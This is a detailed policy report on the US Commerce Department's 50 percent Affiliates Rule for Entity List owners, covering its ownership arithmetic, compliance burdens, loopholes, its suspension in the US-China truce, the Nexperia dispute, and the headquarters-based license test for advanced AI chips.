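If one listed owner holds 30 percent of a foreign company and another holds 25 percent, the rule covers the company because their stakes add up to 55 percent. Neither stake would be enough alone. The owners do not have to know each other or cooperate.

In an example BIS gives in the Federal Register, Company A is on the Entity List, needs a license for everything subject to the EAR and faces a presumption of denial. Company B is also listed, but it needs a license only for goods on the Commerce Control List, and BIS reviews its applications case by case. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15. Their combined 50 percent is just enough for the rule to cover C, and A's stricter terms apply. BIS adds that A's terms would still apply if A owned 15 percent and B owned 35. By the same reasoning, if an owner under strict terms held 1 percent of a company and a more leniently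 treated owner held 49, the strict terms would apply.

Company C in turn owns 50 percent of Company D, so the rule covers D on the same terms. A and B together have an economic share in D of only 25 percent, which is half of a half. Davis Polk describes OFAC's version of this as a light switch, because a company is either fully restricted or not restricted at all, and the restriction doesn't weaken on the way down. After *n* links of 50 percent each, the top owner's economic share is:

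economic share = 0.5ⁿ

After three links it is 12.5 percent, and the company at the bottom is as restricted as the one at the top.

The same principle leaves some companies outside the rule even though a listed owner has a much larger interest in them. Suppose a listed company holds 49 percent of a middle company. The middle company holds 60 percent of a data center business, and the listed company holds the other 40 percent directly. The listed company's economic share of the data center business is 0.49 × 60 + 40, or about 69 percent. But it owns less than half of the middle company, so OFAC ignores the middle company's stake and counts only the direct 40 percent. Davis Polk notes that BIS has not expressly adopted this part of OFAC's method, though BIS said it was adopting OFAC's rule, which suggests that it would reach the same result.

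| Who owns the customer | Share the rule counts | Listed owners' economic share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two listed owners, with 30 and 25 percent | 55% | 55% | Covered |
| A listed owner at the top of a chain of three 50 percent holdings | 50% | 12.5% | Covered |
| A listed owner with 49 percent | 49% | 49% | Not covered, but a red flag |
| A listed owner with 40 percent directly, and 49 percent of the company that holds the other 60 | 40% | 69.4% | Probably not covered, but a red flag |

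The strictest-owner principle extends to the foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made goods under American control. In another of BIS's examples, Company E holds 35 percent of Company G, and E's entry carries the footnote for Russian and Belarusian military buyers. Company F holds 15 percent, and its entry carries the footnote that BIS wrote for Huawei in 2020. A seller to G must apply both sets of product rules. So if Huawei held 15 percent of a company it does not run, and other listed parties held 35 percent, a chip made in Taiwan could come under American control when it goes to that company.

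BIS attached one footnote to certain companies because they might develop or produce advanced chips. Under the Affiliates Rule, a subsidiary that has nothing to do with chips inherits the same footnote and the same presumption of denial. The National Foreign Trade Council (2025), an association of American exporters and multinationals, called this unfair. It also found that the text could be read to apply a parent's strict footnote to a majority-owned company that BIS had listed separately on milder terms, overriding the entry that the committee wrote for that company. The council doubted that BIS intended this and asked the agency to add the word "non-listed".

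### What a seller has to do

Before the rule, a seller could look up a customer's name in the government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the names on US restriction lists. BIS acknowledged that under the rule the list would no longer be exhaustive. Sellers now had what BIS called an affirmative duty to find out who owned the other parties to a sale, and what the duty required depended on what the seller already knew.

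If the seller knows that listed parties own half of the customer or more, it needs whatever license a sale to those owners would require. If it knows that the customer has a listed owner but cannot find out the percentage, Red Flag 29, which BIS added to its guidance, requires it to establish the figure, apply for a license or find a license exception. An application has to name the listed owners and explain what the seller did to investigate and why it failed. If BIS finds during its review that their holdings total less than 50 percent, it returns the application, noting that no license is needed. ArentFox Schiff asked what happens if BIS can't determine the percentage either, which the agency had not explained.

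A seller is strictly liable even if it does not know that its customer has a listed owner, and BIS considers knowledge only when setting the penalty. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) pointed out that no screening tool has complete ownership data, and questioned whether full compliance would be possible if BIS pursued companies whose tools had missed an owner. The National Foreign Trade Council thought a cautious company would have to recheck its customers before every shipment, since ownership can change between orders.

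BIS eased the transition with a temporary general license, as it had for Huawei in 2019. The license let sellers keep supplying unlisted affiliates in a group of allied and partner countries. Elsewhere, except in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, it covered only affiliates that were joint ventures with an unlisted company headquartered in the United States or one of those partner countries. Orchid Singapore would have qualified, despite being wholly Chinese-owned, because Singapore is in the group. Palm Data would not have, because Malaysia is outside the group and the company's other owner is Malaysian.

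The rule seems to have been drafted in haste. Its introduction gave November 28, 2025, as the last day of the temporary license, but the regulation itself gave December 1, and the National Foreign Trade Council's letter used November 30. None of these dates mattered, because BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) halted the whole rule earlier in November.

BIS did not apply the rule to the Unverified List or to denial orders. The Unverified List names parties whose use of American goods BIS could not check for reasons beyond the US government's control, and BIS may not have that difficulty with their subsidiaries. Denial orders bar a person from export trade, and BIS already had a procedure for extending them to related persons, who receive notice and a chance to respond. Affiliates of Entity List companies received neither notice nor a chance to respond before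 the rule covered them.

A restricted affiliate can ask to be excluded by requesting a change to its owner's entry, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). The committee must approve the change unanimously, even though the affiliate was restricted without a vote. BIS expected about 35 such requests a year.

### How many companies the rule would cover

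Nobody has published a complete count. The most specific figure comes from WireScreen (2025), which sells data on the ownership of Chinese businesses. In its records as of October 18, 2025, it found more than 20,000 companies in China in which Entity List or other restricted parties held 50 percent or more, alone or together. WireScreen described this as a more than fifteenfold increase over the roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the Entity List.

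That ratio overstates what the rule would restrict in practice. The 20,000 include closed companies, which buy nothing, and companies whose registration the authorities have revoked. The total also includes affiliates of military end users and sanctioned parties, while the 1,300 covers only the Entity List. WireScreen found that only about a third of Entity List companies had even one active subsidiary above the threshold, which suggests that most of the added companies belong to a minority of large groups. However, WireScreen's figure leaves out affiliates outside China, which matter most for purchases through third countries.

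Kharon, another vendor of screening data, did look outside China. Before BIS announced the rule, Kharon reported that a 50 percent rule would cover thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions, compared with 3,396 parties then on the Entity List. Most were in China and Russia, but hundreds were in places such as Singapore, Japan, the European Union and the United States. The rule that BIS adopted would exempt the American ones. Both vendors gain from large numbers because companies would need screening data to comply.

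The Semiconductor Industry Association put the number of additional companies covered by the rule in the thousands and possibly tens of thousands, as did *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The association started from the size of the existing lists, which included more than 3,000 parties on the Entity List, 400 military end users and over 13,000 sanctioned parties. The National Foreign Trade Council cited estimates that the rule would make the Entity List more than ten times as long. These sources don't support an estimate much more precise than thousands, and perhaps well over ten thousand.

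BIS predicted 245 additional license applications a year, or about one for every 80 affected companies by WireScreen's figure. The National Foreign Trade Council considered the BIS estimate much too low. Both BIS's and WireScreen's numbers could be roughly right, because many of these subsidiaries may never buy anything subject to the EAR, and sellers who face a presumption of denial often drop the customer instead of applying. In that case the number of applications would be a poor measure of how much trade the rule had stopped.

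### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

BIS has said that the rule concerns ownership only, so it does not cover a company that a listed entity controls with less than half the shares. In an ordinary company, ownership and control usually go together, since whoever has most of the shares can choose the directors. But a company can separate them in several ways.

The simplest is dilution. A listed company stays on the list until the committee removes it, but a company that is restricted only through its owners can change its owners. Suppose listed parties hold a fraction *p* of a subsidiary's *N* shares. The subsidiary can take itself below 50 percent by issuing new shares to someone else, and it needs to issue:

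new shares > (2p − 1) × N

If listed parties hold 60 of 100 shares, issuing 21 more to an outside investor cuts their stake to 49.6 percent. In a joint venture split exactly in half, one new share is enough. A wholly owned subsidiary has to more than double its share count, so its parent gives up half of the future profits. But the new investor may be friendly, such as a former executive or a business partner, and special voting shares or a shareholders' agreement can leave the old parent in charge.

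BIS anticipated some of this. It treats a significant minority stake, overlapping boards or other signs of control as a red flag that requires the seller to inquire further. It also reminds sellers that they may not supply any company, related or not, if they know it is acting as a front for a listed one. Both safeguards depend on the seller learning of the arrangement, and they restrict goods going to the listed company, whereas the 50 percent test restricts the subsidiary itself. The rule therefore no longer covers a subsidiary that buys servers for its own business once the listed company's stake has been diluted below 50 percent.

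The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had not defined "significant minority ownership" and that OFAC's rule contained no such term. The first complaint is fair, but the second is less so, because OFAC also urged caution in its 2014 guidance where a sanctioned party has a "significant ownership interest that is less than 50 percent", and did not define that phrase either.

Control by contract is a bigger gap, and common among Chinese internet companies. Chinese law limits or prohibits foreign ownership in many online businesses, which made it hard for these companies to raise money from foreign investors. From about 2000 they adopted a structure that accountants call a variable interest entity. Investors buy shares in a holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands. The holding company owns a subsidiary in China, but the business that holds the operating licenses belongs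 on paper to the founders or other trusted Chinese citizens.

Contracts connect the two. The licensed business pays the subsidiary most of its profits as service fees. The licensed business's shareholders pledge their shares to the subsidiary, give it an option to buy them and sign over their voting rights. American accounting rules require the holding company to include the licensed business in its own accounts, as though it were a subsidiary, because the holding company receives the profits and makes the decisions.

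If BIS lists the Cayman holding company, the rule also covers the Chinese subsidiary, which the holding company wholly owns, but not the licensed business, in which it has no shares. The contracts are a plain sign of control, and a company with shares on an American exchange discloses them in its public filings, so a diligent seller would have a red flag to resolve. The seller would need a license only if the goods were going to the listed company. If BIS listed the licensed business instead, the holding company and the rest of the group would be free to buy, because the licensed business does not own them.

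The gap matters less for advanced AI chips in China, where sales need a license whoever the buyer is. It matters for ordinary servers, software and components that need a license only because a party to the sale is listed.

State ownership causes errors in both directions. The Chinese central government holds its biggest industrial companies through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which supervises roughly a hundred groups. BIS has listed many companies and institutes within those groups, but common state ownership does not count as a link between them. If only one of two groups is listed, the rule treats them as unrelated, even though the same agency supervises both and helps choose their top managers.

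When listed state companies hold shares, the rule can cover businesses that pose little risk. If three of them owned 20, 20 and 15 percent of a regional water company, their combined 55 percent would bring it under the rule even if none of them had any say in its management. The National Foreign Trade Council warned that, because Chinese state holdings are complex, the rule would cover companies with only the most tenuous connections.

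The state can also have influence without much ownership. In 2021 a government-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in Beijing and received one of its three board seats. No threshold based on the size of a shareholding would cover a stake like that.

### A lower threshold or a test of control

BIS asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent, and a heading in its explanation mentions the need for the rule "or a Stricter Rule". One reasonable argument for a lower threshold is that a holder with 30 or 40 percent can often choose the board when the other shares are spread among many small investors. A lower threshold would also make it harder to avoid the rule through dilution. To bring its stake in a wholly owned subsidiary below 25 percent, a parent would have to give up more than three-quarters of the company, compared with just over half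 under the 50 percent threshold.

But a lower threshold could restrict companies in which the listed party has only a small stake, because the rule treats each company that meets the threshold as if it were listed itself. With a threshold of 25 percent, a chain of three 25 percent holdings would restrict a company in which the listed party's economic share was about 1.6 percent. A lower threshold would also not cover variable interest entities, in which the holding company owns no equity.

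A test of control would cover both diluted subsidiaries and variable interest entities, and it has precedents. According to the OFAC guidance, some American sanctions programs, then including those on Cuba and Sudan, covered companies based on ownership or control. The European Union and Britain apply their asset freezes to companies that a sanctioned person either owns or controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association suggested criteria for BIS's red flag drawn from American reviews of foreign investment: a dominant minority stake, board seats or proxy votes, special shares, and arrangements among minority shareholders to act together. The association meant these to clarify the red flag, not to widen the rule, but they would serve as a first draft of a control test.

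A test based on control can reach very far when a state is involved. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the English Court of Appeal remarked that, as the British rules were worded, President Putin might count as controlling every company in Russia. A few weeks later, another English judge read the test more narrowly. If the United States adopted a control test, regulators would have to decide how to treat the Chinese government's influence over private companies, and a broad answer could extend one listing to a large part of the Chinese economy.

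A control test would be hard for exporters to apply because they have limited evidence of who controls a customer. Officials who review foreign investments can require companies to hand over contracts and board papers, but an exporter has only what its customer chooses to show it, what is public and what it can buy from a data vendor. Strict liability for failing to discover a private voting agreement would punish sellers for facts they could not have learned. A test that applied only when the seller knew of the control would be fairer, but it would be close to the red flag that BIS already has, except that it would require a license instead of an inquiry.

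Exporters opposed any tightening, and most of their arguments also applied to the rule as it stood. When BIS asked about lowering the threshold, the National Foreign Trade Council firmly opposed it, arguing that this would shrink the pool of customers without an obvious gain in security. Access to company records varies by country, and taking them abroad for an American license application can break local law. The Semiconductor Industry Association added that asking about a customer's military ties might count as espionage in some places. Screening companies use different data, so two sellers could check the same customer in good faith and get opposite answers. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents over 1,200 technology companies, called the rule "unworkable" as drafted (CTA).

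The exporters' other main argument was that foreign suppliers would take their business. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that allied governments have no equivalent of the Entity List, and that the rule would mostly affect everyday products that need no license for ordinary buyers. The argument is strong for those products, because a subsidiary that cannot buy an American component can often buy a similar one from Europe or Japan. It is much weaker for the most powerful AI chips, which have few substitutes and nearly always depend on American technology, wherever they are made. A strict test that applied only to such chips would cost exporters less than one that applied to all products.

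Some of the industry's proposals would have shifted part of the work back to the government. The National Foreign Trade Council asked BIS to publish a watchlist of companies it knew to be half owned by listed parties. BIS had said it might name some affiliates in guidance, as OFAC does. Such a list would help sellers identify existing subsidiaries, but it would go out of date whenever a listed company registered a new one, which was the problem BIS had set out to solve.

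In August 2026, with the rule still suspended, Business Software Alliance's *Request for Meeting Regarding the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) asked for time to build and test screening systems, because each company would have to wait in turn for BIS's guidance, the data providers and the screening vendors. It also asked BIS to consider an exception or a delay for subsidiaries registered in a group of countries, mostly American allies and partners. A delay would be a modest concession, but a permanent exception would let listed companies avoid the rule by registering new subsidiaries in those countries. Kharon had already found hundreds of their subsidiaries in such countries.

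## What happened when the Affiliates Rule took effect

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks, from September 29 to November 10, 2025. BIS then suspended it under a trade truce with China and later extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. The best-known company it covered was Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a listed Chinese owner. A dispute over who should run Nexperia stopped production at some of its customers, though the American rule was only one of the causes.

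### From the rule to the truce

On October 9, 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, China's Ministry of Commerce announced new controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines that come mostly from China. The controls resembled American ones. A company outside China would need a Chinese license to sell certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The ministry would also normally refuse licenses for companies on its own restriction lists and for subsidiaries in which those companies held 50 percent or more, the same ownership threshold BIS used.

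In the CNN report *How a Dutch chipmaker got caught up in the US-China tech war*, Liu described the rare-earth controls as a reaction to the Affiliates Rule. Rules this detailed usually take longer than ten days to write, so the ministry had probably drafted most of them already and was waiting for an occasion to issue them. President Trump responded by threatening steep new tariffs.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The same day, the US Treasury Secretary said in a television interview that the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule. The White House confirmed this on November 1, and BIS formally suspended the rule on November 10. Egan, Fisch and colleagues report in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, a law firm's briefing, that China agreed in return to suspend its new controls for the same one-year period. BIS suspended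 the rule for all listed owners, including those with no connection to China.

Under the suspension, the rule was to return automatically on November 10, 2026. The day before, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect and postponed the return until January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason in the notice, but a Digitimes headline, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), tied the extension to the truce.

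China extended two of its own suspensions by two months. The first suspended an April 2025 ban on supplying 16 American entities with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The ministry attributed that extension to the eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The second suspended a near-total ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and now runs until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China had imposed that ban in December 2024, the day after BIS added about 140 companies, including Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, to the Entity List.

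### Nexperia and its listed owner

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, has over 12,500 employees and ships more than 110 billion products a year. Most are simple, cheap parts such as switches and logic chips, which are far less powerful than AI processors. Cars use them in airbag sensors, window controls and power management (Euronews, 2025).

Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company with some state shareholders, bought Nexperia in stages between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The Netherlands had no formal system for screening such purchases when Wingtech took over, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025).

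When BIS listed Wingtech in December 2024, Nexperia could keep buying American goods because it was a separate company. The Affiliates Rule ended that on September 29, 2025, because Wingtech owned all of Nexperia. Nexperia acknowledged in its *Update on company developments* (2025) that the rule covered it and pointed to the 60-day grace period under the temporary general license. The license allowed sales to Nexperia in the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, but not to its plants in China or Malaysia unless they were joint ventures with a qualifying partner.

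On September 30, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block decisions that might harm the company's production capacity, knowledge or continuity for up to a year, while ordinary production was to continue. He kept the order confidential until it leaked on October 12.

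Several Nexperia executives petitioned the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes over how companies are run, on October 1. Almost immediately, the court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who is also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. After a hearing, it gave an independent director the deciding vote and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator.

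On October 4, China's Ministry of Commerce barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, which cut the wafers into chips, then package and test them. The plant in Dongguan, in southern China, had handled about 70 percent of shipments, the head of the Chinese unit told Yicai Global in *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The ban cut off most of the company's output.

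The European carmakers' association, ACEA, warned that stocks of Nexperia parts might run out within weeks, the trade publication Just Auto reported. Other suppliers made similar chips, but getting them approved for use in cars and increasing their production would take several months. Some of Nexperia's customers had to stop production, Karremans later told parliament.

China eased the ban as part of the truce. After the Busan meeting, its commerce ministry said it would exempt Nexperia exports that met its criteria, and on November 9 it announced exemptions for civilian uses, according to *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (Baptista, 2025). Karremans suspended his order on November 19, but the court's measures stayed in force.

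### What the American rule caused

The rule's direct legal effect was to require licenses for sales to Nexperia. Those requirements lasted six weeks, and the temporary license softened them. They did not cause the shortage of car parts. In a letter to parliament of November 19, 2025, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs blamed the shortage on uncertainty and long delays in China's licensing process (*Bedrijfslevenbeleid*, 2025).

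China most likely imposed its ban because of the Dutch intervention. The ban applied only to Nexperia and came within days of the minister's order and Zhang's suspension. China's commerce ministry has blamed the Dutch side for the disruption. But the American rule had taken effect that same week, and the two presidents' agreement covered both the rule and the chips. According to *Nexperia allowed to resume exports from China following Trump-Xi talks* (Tom's Hardware, 2025), the Chinese ministry announced the exemptions together with the postponement of the American rule.

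It is harder to determine how far American pressure caused the Dutch intervention. Karremans gave only Dutch and European reasons. In an October 14 letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Bedrijfslevenbeleid*, 2025), he accused Zhang of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned outside the Nexperia group. He said he had not received instructions from any country or consulted one before issuing the order.

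The court case also rested on how Zhang ran the company. *Dutch Government Uses Rare Emergency Powers to Intervene in Chinese-Owned Nexperia* (2025), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, identified the two main grounds as conflict-of-interest transactions and a failure to carry out promised governance changes. One allegation concerned silicon wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch Nexperia takeover saga partly driven by CEO misappropriating USD200 million* reported that Nexperia had needed less than $100 million worth of the wafers at issue, and that Zhang had dismissed financial officers and the head of the legal department when they complained. Wingtech rejects the case against it and has called the Dutch government's action geopolitical bias.

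The evidence of American influence comes mostly from the court record. According to the minutes of a June 12, 2025 meeting, a US bureau concerned with arms proliferation told Dutch officials that Zhang's position as both owner and chief executive was "problematic". It added, "It is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced" if Nexperia was to qualify for an exemption from the Entity List. The Dutch ministry had also warned Nexperia that an ownership rule might be coming. The minister acted one day after the rule took effect, a coincidence that van Gerven (2025) emphasized in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*.

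Members of the Dutch parliament pressed Karremans on this in a December 2025 debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*. Laurens Dassen of the Volt party found it almost unimaginable that the United States had not been actively involved. Asked about his evidence, Karremans said it was overwhelming and that he had seen it himself but could not disclose it. Another member, Tom van der Lee, thought the minister should have waited for the court and had created a bigger international incident by not doing so. Karremans answered that he could not be sure the executives would sue, and that they could have dropped the case at any time.

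The Dutch interventions would not have freed Nexperia from the American rule, so a desire to do that does not explain them. The minister's order left the company's ownership unchanged. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took away Wingtech's votes, but it stated in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, published in February 2026, that the shares still belonged to Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding. Nexperia would therefore still be a restricted affiliate under the 50 percent test, even though its owner could not dismiss the people running it. Removing Zhang would only have helped Nexperia obtain an exemption, which the Dutch government did seek.

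In its February ruling, the court found indications that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy without internal consultation "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", abandoned agreements with the ministry and restricted the powers of European managers. If so, the prospect of American restrictions put pressure on Zhang, and his response gave the Dutch minister and the court their own reasons to act. The rule was probably not the sole cause of the intervention, but without the listing of Wingtech and the threat to its subsidiaries, the conflict might well have come later or been milder.

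### The dispute in late 2026

By February 2026 Nexperia's Chinese divisions had in effect split from its European and Southeast Asian ones. The court ordered an investigation and kept its measures in place. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May, demanding 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control. In August the Dongguan court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets. Meanwhile the Chinese unit was finding other sources of wafers, and Nexperia was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

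In early November, Nexperia claimed $2 billion in damages from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies, accusing them of building a separate supply chain in China. Wingtech rejected the claim, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Wingtech also disclosed that the Dongguan court had barred six defendants in its own case from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia.

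The Amsterdam court ruled on November 11 that Wingtech must withdraw some of its Chinese claims and must not obstruct the search for a long-term solution. Wingtech said the fines could total up to €300 million. It said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China.

The court-appointed officials who run Nexperia may now look for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported Wingtech's claim that they had proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest, leaving Wingtech with a minority stake. The officials denied that they were preparing to sell a majority or trying to divide the company, but argued that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia's ability to operate, partly because of export controls.

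If the Affiliates Rule came back, it would treat these outcomes differently. Giving Wingtech its votes back would not change Nexperia's status, because the rule is based on share ownership and Wingtech already owns all the shares. Selling more than half of the European and Southeast Asian business would take it outside the rule, although a large remaining Wingtech stake would be a red flag for companies selling to that business. The Chinese companies would still be covered. Even while suspended, the rule can therefore affect what a company is worth to its investors and how they might divide it.

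Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, to 2.1 billion yuan. Yicai Global attributed this to the dispute, but some of the fall came from Wingtech's original Entity List entry, which had led it to sell its contract-manufacturing business in 2025.

### Why the United States suspended the rule

One explanation is that the rule was too broad to keep. The Federal Register lists 29 public comments on it, and the trade associations described earlier called it unworkable, unclear or likely to drive foreign customers away. The scope of the suspension fits this explanation, because BIS also suspended the rule for companies with Russian owners, for example, and China had no obvious reason to bargain on their behalf.

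The timing fits less well with the explanation that BIS suspended the rule mainly because it was too broad. The comment period ended on October 29, 2025, and the Treasury Secretary announced the suspension the next day. BIS did not respond to the comments when it suspended the rule. In the 2026 extension, it said it had not considered them for that decision either, but would do so in later rulemakings. If breadth had been the main problem, BIS could have used the year to write a narrower rule, but it did not.

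The other explanation is that the rule was valuable enough to trade. The two governments exchanged one-year suspensions, and both announced two-month extensions a year later. BIS also suspended the rule without repealing it, so it returns by default when the suspension ends, which preserves it as a bargaining tool. Egan and colleagues, citing broad bipartisan support, advised companies to prepare for its return.

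However, the successful trade is weak evidence that the rule worked as an export control. China gave up measures it had announced only ten days after the rule took effect, so the exchange mostly put both sides back where they had been in September 2025. The trade shows that China wanted the rule gone, but six weeks under a temporary license could not show whether the rule would have kept American goods away from listed companies.

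Bargaining better explains when the suspension came and how long it lasted. The rule's breadth probably made the concession easier, because a rule that covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries also burdened the American companies that sold to them. BIS still tightened other controls during the truce, and its remote-access rule for AI computing power took effect ten days after it extended the suspension.

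### What still applies

During the suspension, sellers still need licenses for companies that BIS has named. On the day it suspended the Affiliates Rule, BIS removed a Chinese subsidiary of the American distributor Arrow Electronics from the Entity List, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025). Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) stayed on the list because it is unrelated to the American group. A seller still has to check which of the two companies its customer is.

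Sellers still need a license for goods that an unlisted subsidiary will pass on to a listed parent, and they still have to resolve red flags. The controls on advanced AI chips and the Treasury's 50 percent rule remain in force.

There was some confusion about whether the suspension covered Red Flag 29, the duty to establish a listed owner's percentage. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* (2025) compared the instruction numbers in the suspension with those in the original rule and raised the concern that BIS had left the red flag in force. The numbers more likely refer to the suspension's own instructions, some of which removed the new text at once while others would restore it a year later. The 2026 extension supports this reading because it lists the part of the regulations containing the red flags among those it suspends.

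ArentFox Schiff warned that a seller could agree to supply a listed company's subsidiary now and need a license to finish the job later. A company that signs a three-year maintenance contract with such a subsidiary in December 2026 could face that problem within weeks, because the rule returns after January 10, 2027, unless BIS extends the suspension again.

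## The headquarters test for AI chips

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule gives little relief to companies that sell advanced AI chips. Since November 17, 2023, they have needed a license to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company itself operates. The requirement applies even if BIS has not listed the company or any of its owners.

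### The rule of October 2023

The first AI chip controls from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in October 2022, applied to shipments to China and Macau. A Chinese company could still put the same chips in a data center abroad. A year later, BIS said the headquarters test was meant to stop companies from China and other D:5 countries from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training their AI models there.

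The October 2023 rule also extended the destination controls to two more groups of countries, D:1 and D:4, because BIS feared that chips would pass through them to China. BIS uses these groups for national security and missile concerns, and at the time they included Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. The rule exempted countries that also belong to A:5 or A:6, the groups of close American partners.

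Every buyer in a D:1 or D:4 country needed a license, and the location of the headquarters determined how BIS would review the application. In a country outside D:1, D:4 and D:5, such as Singapore, the location of the headquarters determined whether the seller needed a license. The table shows how the 2023 rule treated a powerful data center chip when the buyer was the fictional Orchid group of Beijing or a Japanese company.

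| Where the chip goes | Orchid subsidiary | Subsidiary of a Japanese company |
|---|---|---|
| China | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| United Arab Emirates | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of approval |
| Singapore | License, presumption of denial | No license |

The last row has since changed. On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring a license for every shipment of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, as long as the seller reports the sale. Elsewhere, a buyer's headquarters in China can create a license requirement.

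Most of the chips come from Taiwan, so the test would have achieved little without a matching change to the foreign direct product rule. BIS extended that rule to shipments anywhere in the world if a company that meets the headquarters test is the purchaser, the end user or an intermediate recipient. A Singapore subsidiary of Orchid therefore can't avoid the rule by having an unrelated warehouse take delivery.

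For some less powerful chips, a seller can notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead of applying for a license. The seller names the model, the quantity, the expected use and a single end user, and BIS has 25 days to decide whether to require an application. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), the notice requirement covers companies from D:5 countries "wherever located". BIS added that a chip within the technical limits could still need a license, because the agency also considers the buyer and the quantity. In April 2024, BIS corrected its general limits on license exceptions to also refer to companies with a D:5 parent.

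### The dispute over 2025 and 2026

For about a year, sellers disagreed about whether the test still applied to the most powerful chips. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to send those chips almost anywhere. Because this worldwide requirement would also cover Chinese subsidiaries, BIS replaced the separate headquarters test for the most powerful chips with it. BIS kept the test for less powerful controlled chips.

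In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), describes the uncertainty that followed. The older headquarters test now existed only in the rule the government had set aside.

On May 31, 2026, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sellers still needed a license, because the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and the promise not to enforce covered only what that rule had added. On June 17, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that this applied to both the top chips and computers containing them.

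In Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official who follows chip controls, argued that sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had been legal over the preceding year because BIS had never updated its regulations to show what it was enforcing. Trump administration officials disputed that a gap had existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The lawyers consulted for the South China Morning Post's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) considered the guidance a clarification, but Beijing still criticized it.

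"Legal" is probably too strong, because the worldwide license requirement stayed in the regulations throughout, and an agency does not repeal a rule by declining to enforce it. McGuire has a better case on fairness, since a seller who read the May 2025 announcement in good faith could easily have concluded that it needed no license for a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia. The guidance supports both readings. BIS told genuine data center operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice, which McGuire read as an admission that shipments had taken place. But BIS also told readers where to find the procedure for reporting their own violations, which would make little sense if no violations were possible.

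Tech Times put the possible gap at 18 months, as did Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim when they called on the Commerce Secretary to testify, according to BTW Media's *Commerce closes AI chip overseas subsidiary loophole*. Both estimates are high, since the guidance came just over 12 months after the announcement and about 16 and a half months after the AI Diffusion Rule. The number of Blackwell chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought in that time matters more, but McGuire said it was still unknown.

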